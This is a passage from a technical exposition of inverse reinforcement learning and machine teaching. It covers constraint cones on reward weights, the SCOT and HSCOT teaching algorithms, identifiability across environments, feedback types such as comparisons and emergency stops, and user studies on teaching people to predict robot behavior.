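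Avis and Jordan's software avoids tolerances by calculating with exact fractions. It also divides each row by the greatest common divisor of its entries instead of by its length, which is usually irrational. The grid's directions become (−1, 0), (1, −10), (1, −1) and (2539, −1000), so duplicates match exactly. This works for any MDP whose features, probabilities and discount factor are fractions, though exact arithmetic is slower.

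### When the shortest list is not unique

If the cone has an interior, the pruned list is unique up to scale. Each constraint on the list then defines its own face of the cone, one dimension lower than the cone, and that face has only one inward perpendicular direction. A set of demonstrations therefore determines the whole cone exactly when it supplies every normal on the pruned list. This can be checked by comparing vectors, without solving more linear programs.

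Ties can force an equality, as when a teacher shows two optimal actions with different feature counts. The minimal set of constraints is then no longer unique. For example, with two weights (w₁, w₂), the constraints with normals (1, 0) and (−1, 0) together force w₁ = 0. The normal (0, 1) requires w₂ ≥ 0, and so does (5, 1), because 5w₁ + w₂ = w₂ when w₁ = 0. Each of these two is redundant given the other and the first pair, since (0, 1) = (5, 1) + 5 · (−1, 0) and (5, 1) = (0, 1) + 5 · (1, 0). The test deletes whichever comes first in the list and keeps the other.

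The cone is correct either way, but comparing vectors no longer reliably shows whether the demonstrations determine it. Suppose that (0, 1) remains on the list and the demonstrations supply (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (5, 1). These vectors already determine the cone, but (0, 1) is not among them, so a teacher who checks the demonstrations against the list will give an unnecessary one. The teacher never stops too early, because demonstrations that supply every listed normal do determine the cone.

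Avis and Jordan's procedure removes the ambiguity by dealing with equalities first. It detects them with a single linear program that maximizes t subject to n_j·w ≥ t for every j (and, for a cone, t ≤ 1). If the maximum is positive, some weights satisfy every constraint strictly and there are no hidden equalities. If it is zero, further programs identify which constraints always hold with equality, and the procedure uses these to eliminate variables. In the example, eliminating w₁ turns (0, 1) and (5, 1) into the same constraint on w₂, so the procedure drops one as a duplicate. A teacher could apply the same substitution to the normals from each demonstration before comparing them with the list.

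### Choosing demonstrations to cover the list

Brown and Niekum's algorithm for choosing demonstrations, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), computes the teacher's optimal policy and its constraints, then removes the redundant constraints. It generates candidate demonstrations by following the policy from each possible starting state, then repeatedly picks the one that covers the most remaining constraints until all are covered.

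For the grid, the pruned list is (−1, 0) and (2.539, −1). The walk from cell 2 produces both constraints, so SCOT selects it and stops. Without pruning, the list would also contain (1, −1) and (0.1, −1). The walk from cell 2 produces (1, −1) too, because it passes through cell 4, but only cell 1 produces (0.1, −1). SCOT would therefore add a second demonstration that gives the learner no new information.

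The loop ends only if the candidates can cover the list. Brown and Niekum's proof that SCOT always terminates relies on the teacher being able to demonstrate every optimal action. But the list includes constraints from all states, and the candidates may not supply all of them. If the agent always starts in cell 5, no candidate supplies (2.539, −1), and the algorithm as written would add useless demonstrations forever. Stopping when no candidate covers anything new would fix this.

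Picking the demonstration that covers the most remaining constraints at each step doesn't always give the smallest set. Suppose there are six constraints, and one demonstration covers the first three, another covers the last three, and a third covers two from each half. SCOT picks the third first because it covers four constraints, and then has to add the other two, which would have been enough on their own.

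Brown and Niekum state that SCOT is a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest number of demonstrations. That factor, about 63%, applies to the related problem of covering as many constraints as possible with a fixed number of demonstrations. When every constraint must be covered, the standard bound is that greedy selection like SCOT's uses at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times the minimum number of demonstrations, where d is the most constraints that any one demonstration covers. With four actions, a demonstration of a single state-action pair supplies at most three constraints, so the bound is at most about 1.83 times the minimum.

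### SCOT against the volume method

The table gives Brown and Niekum's full results for SCOT and for Cakmak and Lopes's volume method on the 20 random nine-by-nine grids, with eight features and a discount factor of 0.95. A Bayesian learner inferred a reward from the chosen state-action pairs, and Brown and Niekum checked the resulting policy against the true reward.

| Method | State-action pairs | Policy loss | Wrong actions | Time (seconds) |
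|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 10⁴ samples | 3.85 | 1.722 | 44.1% | 248 |
| Volume, 10⁵ samples | 5.15 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 10⁶ samples | 6.65 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
| Volume, 10⁷ samples | 8.45 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| Random pairs | 17.70 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT without pruning | 66.74 | 0.001 | 0.617% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.16 | 0.001 | 0.667% | 0.965 |

The volume method stopped only when no further pair reduced its estimate, so with more samples it could detect smaller reductions and choose more pairs. SCOT chose 17.16 pairs on average, which is at most 1.83 times the minimum, so covering the pruned lists takes at least 9.4 pairs on average. The volume method chose only 8.45 with ten million samples, so it must have left some of the cones incomplete, unless ties inflated SCOT's count.

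Part of SCOT's advantage is that it shows more pairs. A random set of about the same size had a far lower loss than the volume method's smaller, carefully chosen set. But the choice of pairs also matters, since the random pairs led to wrong actions in 10% of states, compared with less than 1% for SCOT.

Without pruning, SCOT demonstrated about 67 of the 81 states, nearly four times as many as with pruning, and took thirteen times as long. The error rate was slightly lower, which Brown and Niekum attribute to randomness in the learner rather than to the extra pairs. Solving the linear programs therefore saves time overall, because it leaves a much smaller covering problem. In later work with several environments, Larian and colleagues only merge duplicates when they define the list of constraints to cover, so the list can include constraints that follow from a combination of others.

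The volume method also performs poorly with more features. Brown and Niekum ran another test on six-by-six grids, using six-step demonstrations and a deterministic teacher, which removes the difficulty with ties. SCOT chose more demonstrations as the number of features rose. The volume method's count levelled off and then fell slightly, although more features should require more evidence. The volume method also took nearly a thousand times as long as SCOT.

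### What else a teaching set can measure

SCOT needs the true reward, so a learner can't use it to decide what to ask. Brown and Niekum use it as a benchmark for learners that choose their own questions. On 100 random ten-by-ten grids with ten features, they compared several strategies for choosing the next state for the teacher to demonstrate from. Asking about the state where the learner was least certain of the best action did no better in the end than asking at random. Asking about the state where the learner's policy risked the largest loss performed almost as well as SCOT.

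They also propose a learner that assumes its teacher picks informative demonstrations. It favors rewards under which the demonstrations are optimal and also compare well with those SCOT would choose for the same reward. Suppose that, in the grid, the teacher may show only one walk and starts it in cell 5. For a teacher with weights (−1, −4), this is a poor choice, since starting in cell 2 would have supplied both needed constraints. For a teacher with weights (−1, −2), whose policy takes the shortcut, the needed normals are (1, −1) and (−2.539, 1), and no single walk supplies both. Starting in cell 5 supplies the first and is as good as any other choice. The learner would therefore lean towards (−1, −2), although both rewards make the walk optimal.

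In a simulated task of sorting balls into bins, tested with 50 random rewards, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. SCOT generated the demonstrations, so the learner's assumption about the teacher was true by construction. If a teacher with weights (−1, −4) started in cell 5 only because the agent happened to be there, the same reasoning would lead the learner to infer the wrong reward.

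## Combining constraints from several environments and kinds of feedback

A teacher with weights (−1, −4) can show its choice in every cell of the six-cell grid and still leave the learner unsure whether grey is three times as bad as white or a hundred times, because the detour is optimal either way. To put an upper limit on how bad grey is, the teacher needs another environment, where an agent with its weights would rather cross a grey cell than go around it.

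Suppose there is such a place, a one-way track with a single fork. From a white cell, the left branch leads through one grey cell to a white terminal cell. The right branch leads to the same terminal cell through seven white cells. Going left has feature counts (1.81, 0.9) and going right has (6.1258, 0), so the returns under (−1, −4) are −5.41 and −6.13. The agent goes left, which gives the constraint

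w · (−4.3158, 0.9) ≥ 0, or w₁ ≥ 4.795w₀.

Grey is therefore at most 4.795 times as bad as white. The agent has the same weights in both environments, so the weights must satisfy both sets of inequalities. With K environments and an optimal policy π_k in each, the consistent weights are

BEC₁(π₁) ∩ BEC₂(π₂) ∩ … ∩ BEC_K(π_K).

The combined constraints again define a polyhedral cone that contains the true weights, and linear programming can remove the redundant ones as before. Here it leaves w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ and w₁ ≥ 4.795w₀, which together imply w₀ ≤ 0. The cone's angle shrinks from 21.5° to 9.7°. The cone no longer contains the centroid of the detour cone, (−0.131, −0.667), which makes grey 5.08 times as bad as white.

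### Directions that one environment leaves open

A second environment can also constrain reward directions that the first leaves undetermined. The lineality space of the combined cone is the intersection of the separate lineality spaces, so a direction remains undetermined only if it is undetermined in every environment. For example, a second map can constrain the weight of a color that is missing from the first. Similarly, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal in the version of the grid that never ends, and watching the same agent in the version that ends removes this ambiguity.

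Larian and colleagues prove that more feedback from the first environment can't close such a gap. Let Φ(ξ) be the total discounted features of a trajectory ξ, and let V₁ be the span of all differences Φ(ξ) − Φ(ξ′) between possible trajectories in the first environment. Define V₂ the same way for the second. If V₂ contains a vector outside V₁, then some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but conflict with feedback from the second.

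The proof moves the true weights w\* in a direction perpendicular to V₁:

1. Take a vector in V₂ that is not in V₁, and let u be its component perpendicular to V₁. Then u·Δ = 0 for every difference Δ in the first environment, so w\* + εu ranks all trajectories there exactly as w\* does, however large ε is.
2. Since u is not perpendicular to V₂, the second environment has a difference Δ′ with w\*·Δ′ ≥ 0 and u·Δ′ ≠ 0. Choose the sign of u that makes u·Δ′ negative.
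3. Once ε exceeds w\*·Δ′ / |u·Δ′|, the product (w\* + εu)·Δ′ is negative, so w\* + εu violates a constraint that w\* satisfies.

In the never-ending grid, the white and grey counts of every trajectory add up to 10, so all differences are multiples of (1, −1) and u can be (1, 1). In the grid that ends, going straight home from cell 3 instead of bumping into the edge first gives a difference Δ′ in the direction (−1, 0). Here w\*·Δ′ = 1 and u·Δ′ = −1, so adding εu to w\* reverses the preference for going straight home whenever ε is above 1. With ε = 2, the weights become (1, −2). They give the same ranking of trajectories as w\* = (−1, −4) in the never-ending grid, but an agent with these weights never goes home in the grid that ends.

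The theorem covers feedback of every kind. If the learner sees only demonstrations, a new environment can narrow the cone even when it doesn't enlarge the span. The differences in the six-cell grid already span the whole plane, yet adding the track cut the cone by more than half. Larian and colleagues sampled 200 two-by-three grids with one to five grey cells and computed the cone from all optimal demonstrations in each. Some layouts left a thin wedge, while others, typically those with more grey cells, left a much wider one.

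When every state-action pair has its own reward, each environment leaves |S| dimensions of potential-based terms undetermined. These terms depend on the transitions and the discount factor, so two environments can have few of them in common. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the agents maximize reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an easy way to check whether two environments are enough. For each action, the test places the two environments' matrices I − γT_a side by side, then stacks the results. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that the two |S|-dimensional spaces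 share only the constant rewards. Two environments that differ only in their discount factors can pass this test, provided that the actions lead to sufficiently different places.

Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can determine the reward up to a constant if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. A bonus for sunny days, for example, adds the same amount to the return of every policy. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent can't influence the weather in the new environment either.

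Both results assume that the experts are exactly optimal for their objective. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with approximately optimal experts in which the rank condition holds, but the learned reward performs very poorly in a new environment. The rank condition requires only that two environments differ, so it can hold even when they differ very little. Small errors in the experts' behavior can then outweigh the difference.

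### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

A person can also reveal preferences without demonstrating anything. Larian and colleagues therefore define a generalized BEC. Let D be a set of feedback from any number of environments, in which each item shows that the person prefers some trajectory ξ⁺ to another, ξ⁻. Then

gBEC(D) = {w : w·(Φ(ξ⁺) − Φ(ξ⁻)) ≥ 0 for every such pair in D}.

The definition assumes that the person never makes a mistake. The examples below all start in cell 2 of the six-cell grid, and the person has weights (−1, −4).

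| Feedback | What the person does | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | shows an optimal route | walks home by the detour | w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |
| Comparison | chooses between any two trajectories | prefers the shortcut to waiting in cell 2 forever | w₁ ≥ 9.1w₀ |
| Correction | improves a robot's trajectory, keeping its start | replaces the shortcut with the detour | w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ |
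| Emergency stop | halts a robot | stops it in cell 2, before it enters the grey cell to stay there | w₀ ≥ w₁ |

Larian and colleagues interpret an emergency stop by treating the halted robot as if it stayed in place and kept collecting that state's reward. In the example, its counts are (10, 0), compared with (1, 9) if nobody had stopped it, so the difference is (9, −9). If stopping the robot ended the process instead, the counts would be (1, 0) and the constraint would become w₁ ≤ 0. The learner therefore has to know what value the person assigns to being stopped, which is the same problem as with the reward for being finished.

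### Unlimited feedback and small budgets

In a deterministic environment, all possible comparisons together constrain the weights at least as much as all possible demonstrations. A demonstration shows that an optimal route is at least as good as the others from the same start, which a learner could also find out by asking about each pair. But demonstrations don't show which of two inferior routes is better. In the six-cell grid, they put no upper limit on how bad grey is once it exceeds 2.539 times white, whereas the comparison in the table limits it to 9.1 times white.

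Further comparisons determine the ratio exactly. Starting from cell 2, an agent could enter the grey cell, wait there for two steps and go home, for a return of −11.412 under the true weights. Or it could stay away from home forever and visit the grey cell from time to time, for a return of −10 − 3g, where g is the discounted number of grey visits. The agent can make g any number from 0 to 9 by timing the visits, and the person's preference between the two plans switches at g = 0.471. If white has a cost, the preference switches at that value only when grey is exactly four times as bad as white.

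All of these trajectories start in cell 2, so unlimited corrections would also determine the ratio. Larian and colleagues state that comparisons always leave strictly less ambiguity than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. Their proofs need the assumption, given in the appendix, that some comparison rules out weights that the other kind of feedback allows. This is close to assuming the conclusion, and the assumption is false for corrections in this grid.

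Random transitions are a more serious exception. Suppose a safe action leads to one unit of feature 2, and a risky action leads to one unit of feature 1 or of feature 3 with equal probability. Comparing the three outcomes can show that w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃, but not which action is better. A demonstration of the safe action shows that w₂ ≥ (w₁ + w₃)/2, which doesn't follow from that ranking.

When feedback is scarce, demonstrations have the advantage because each one contains many choices. The walk home from cell 2 supplies twelve inequalities and determines all of BEC(π), while a comparison supplies one. Larian and colleagues tested each kind of feedback with five random queries in a small grid, and demonstrations left the smallest set of weights. They then varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, with 100 random samples for each setting. Comparisons came close to demonstrations at 15 to 20 queries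 but never overtook them, so the evidence that comparisons eventually overtake demonstrations is theoretical. Counting queries also favors demonstrations, since showing a whole route is usually more work than choosing between two.

Many random comparisons cut off little or none of the remaining cone. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* instead constructs each pair of trajectories so that the answer cuts the cone through its center. The number of questions is then at most proportional to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of weights, R the size of the initial region and ε the desired precision. With two weights, each answer can halve the angle, so ten answers would narrow the 21.5° wedge to about 0.02°, but a single wrong answer removes the true weights. The trajectories are hypothetical and don't have to be possible in any environment.

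Whether so much precision is useful depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) argue in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. An agent that will act only in the six-cell grid needs to know only that grey is more than 2.539 times as bad as white. The exact ratio wouldn't change what it does, so ranking every trajectory determines more about the reward than the agent needs. On the track, however, an agent needs to know whether the ratio is above or below 4.795 to choose the right branch.

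### Choosing environments to teach in

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to several environments with Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching (HSCOT). The teacher knows the true weights and lists every distinct constraint that feedback in the training environments could supply. It then applies SCOT's greedy selection twice, first to choose environments that together cover the list and then to choose pieces of feedback within them.

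The experiments tested HSCOT on six-by-six grids and on grids with lava. The lava grids had four features with fixed weights: −1 for distance to the goal, −8 for standing on lava, −2 for being next to it and −0.05 for each step. Each domain had 50 environments with the same weights but different layouts, 10 of which the teacher never saw. A baseline teacher drew the same number of pieces of feedback uniformly at random. A learner inferred a reward from each set of feedback, and its regret was the gap between the best return under the true weights and the return of the resulting policies. All experiments were repeated with 10 random seeds.

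After HSCOT teaching, the learner had zero regret in the held-out six-by-six grids with every kind of feedback, and nearly zero in the held-out lava grids. Random teaching left some regret in every case. In the lava grids, random emergency stops were more informative than random comparisons, because people tend to stop a robot just before it enters lava, while two random trajectories rarely differ in how much lava they touch.

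HSCOT also covered the whole list of constraints, while random teaching covered only a small fraction. This is weaker evidence, since HSCOT runs until it has covered every constraint. Coverage can also understate what a learner knows, because the list isn't fully pruned of redundant constraints.

The table gives the average number of environments each teacher used, out of the 40 available.

| Feedback | Six-by-six grids: HSCOT | Six-by-six grids: random | Lava grids: HSCOT | Lava grids: random |
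|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Corrections | 6.9 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Comparisons | 6.3 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| Emergency stops | 5.8 | 6.9 | 12.0 | 15.0 |

The budgets appear to have been small, since a random teacher that reaches 5.2 of 40 environments on average has given only five or six demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that careful selection matters when feedback is scarce, but not how quickly random teaching would catch up with a larger budget. Even careful selection did not make emergency stops fully reliable. Across all 50 lava grids, the average regret after HSCOT was 0.188 with emergency stops and zero with each of the other three kinds of feedback.

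### A test with two specially built environments

Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build environments needs only two to test whether a robot is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and reward. Those environments can differ in their actions, transitions and starting states. The tester doesn't need to know the robot's reward, and the reward doesn't have to be linear in known features.

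The test works by offering gambles. The tester first rescales its own reward so that the worst state has R = 0 and the best has R = 1. In both test environments, the robot can either stay in its current state s forever or take a gamble. The gamble leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst, and the robot then remains there. Staying is optimal for a robot with reward R′ if

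R′(s) ≥ αR′(best) + (1 − α)R′(worst).

In the first environment, α is below R(s) by a small margin δ, and the robot must stay. In the second, α is above R(s) by δ, and the robot must gamble. The tester keeps α between 0 and 1. A robot that passes both tests in every state has a rescaled reward within δ of the tester's. For example, if the best state has reward −1, the worst −4 and a third −2, the third has a rescaled reward of 2/3. With δ = 0.1, the robot must refuse a 57% chance of the best state and accept a 77% chance.

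A reward error of at most δ per step changes the return of any policy by at most δ/(1 − γ). The robot may overrate its own policy and underrate the best one by that much each, so its loss is at most 2δ/(1 − γ). Setting δ = ε(1 − γ)/2 keeps the loss within ε. Learning a reward from specially built environments takes more environments than testing one, because a learner has to search for each state's reward, while a tester only has to check both sides of a value it already knows. In Amin and Singh's learning method, the number of environments grows with the logarithms of |S| and 1/ε.

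The theorem's assumptions are very strong. The tester must know its own reward in every state, be able to build arbitrary gambles, and see the robot's complete policy in both environments, so "two queries" means two whole policies, each with a choice in every state. The robot must be perfectly rational and have the same reward during the test as afterwards.

Three further conditions are easy to miss:

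- The robot's reward must not be constant, since an indifferent robot could pass by chance. The proof excludes this case without comment by dividing by the range of the robot's reward.
- Brown and colleagues allow the discount factor to vary, but δ depends on it. A test designed for γ = 0.9 guarantees a loss of at most ε there, but only 10ε when γ = 0.99. The tester has to use the largest discount factor that the robot will face.
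- Rescaling removes any constant that the robot adds to its rewards, and such a constant matters when the process can end. The theorem applies only if the end of the process is itself a state with a reward that the test covers.

For a finite set of environments known in advance, Brown and colleagues suggest combining the strict inequalities from all of them. That test needs no specially built environments, but it still has the problem with tied actions.

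### Teaching people what a robot will do

The learner can also be a person trying to predict a robot's behavior. Lee and colleagues studied this in 2022 with the delivery robot that makes a two-action detour around mud. The detour puts a lower limit on how bad mud is. In another environment, the robot walks through mud because going around would take four extra actions, so mud is at most four times as bad as an action. The grid and the track give the same kinds of constraints.

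Lee and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector at 1, so each possible belief about the robot is a point on a sphere. Each demonstration rules out part of the surface, and the remaining area measures how much the person may still be wrong about. The researchers also use the sphere to predict which test questions are hard. For each question, they find the weights that make the correct answer optimal and measure how much this region overlaps with the weights the person may still believe. If the overlap is small, they predict that the question is hard, because few of the person's possible beliefs lead to the right answer.

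In a user study, 216 people watched demonstrations in three domains and then predicted the robot's route in new environments. They found the optimal route in 86% of the questions with a large overlap, 71% of those with a medium overlap and 40% of those with a small one. Choosing demonstrations with the person's expectations in mind raised the score on hard questions from 37% to 44% and lowered it on easy ones from 90% to 83%, with no significant difference overall. Participants performed differently even though their demonstrations gave the same constraints and left the same final area in each domain, so the area doesn't fully measure what people learn.

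*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests during the lesson. Its program represents a person's possible beliefs as many candidate weight vectors. A demonstration favors the candidates that satisfy its constraints. A wrong test answer also adds a constraint, which favors the candidates under which that answer would have been better than the correct one. Candidates on the wrong side of a constraint become exponentially less likely with distance but aren't eliminated at once, so the program can handle a person who seems to learn something and then gets it wrong.

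The 206 participants were divided among three kinds of lesson. One group saw only demonstrations chosen in advance. Another also took tests and saw the correct answers. The last group received further demonstrations and tests after mistakes, until they answered correctly. On the final questions, this last group's average regret was 0.24, which was 43% lower than the 0.42 for demonstrations alone. The group that took tests without further demonstrations had an average regret of 0.29, which did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two domains, and people in the last group did not feel they understood the robot any better than the others did. The study compared whole lessons, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from modeling beliefs with half-spaces and how much from practice and correction.

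*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* tested a different addition, borrowed from mathematics teaching. One group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its predictions, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes came from common mistakes in the data of Lee and colleagues. Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test about a day later. The kind of lesson had no significant effect on either test. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between tests while the group that only predicted got worse, but this difference was not significant either, so it only weakly supports the study's suggestion that explaining helps people remember.

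The explanations are more informative. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly discussed the penalties for different features and the trade-offs between them, as a learner inferring reward weights would. Only two mostly referred back to earlier examples. The people who reasoned about penalties also predicted the robot's routes better than most of the others. These results support modeling a person's beliefs as a set of possible weights, although someone can weigh mud against extra steps without drawing every conclusion the inequalities imply.
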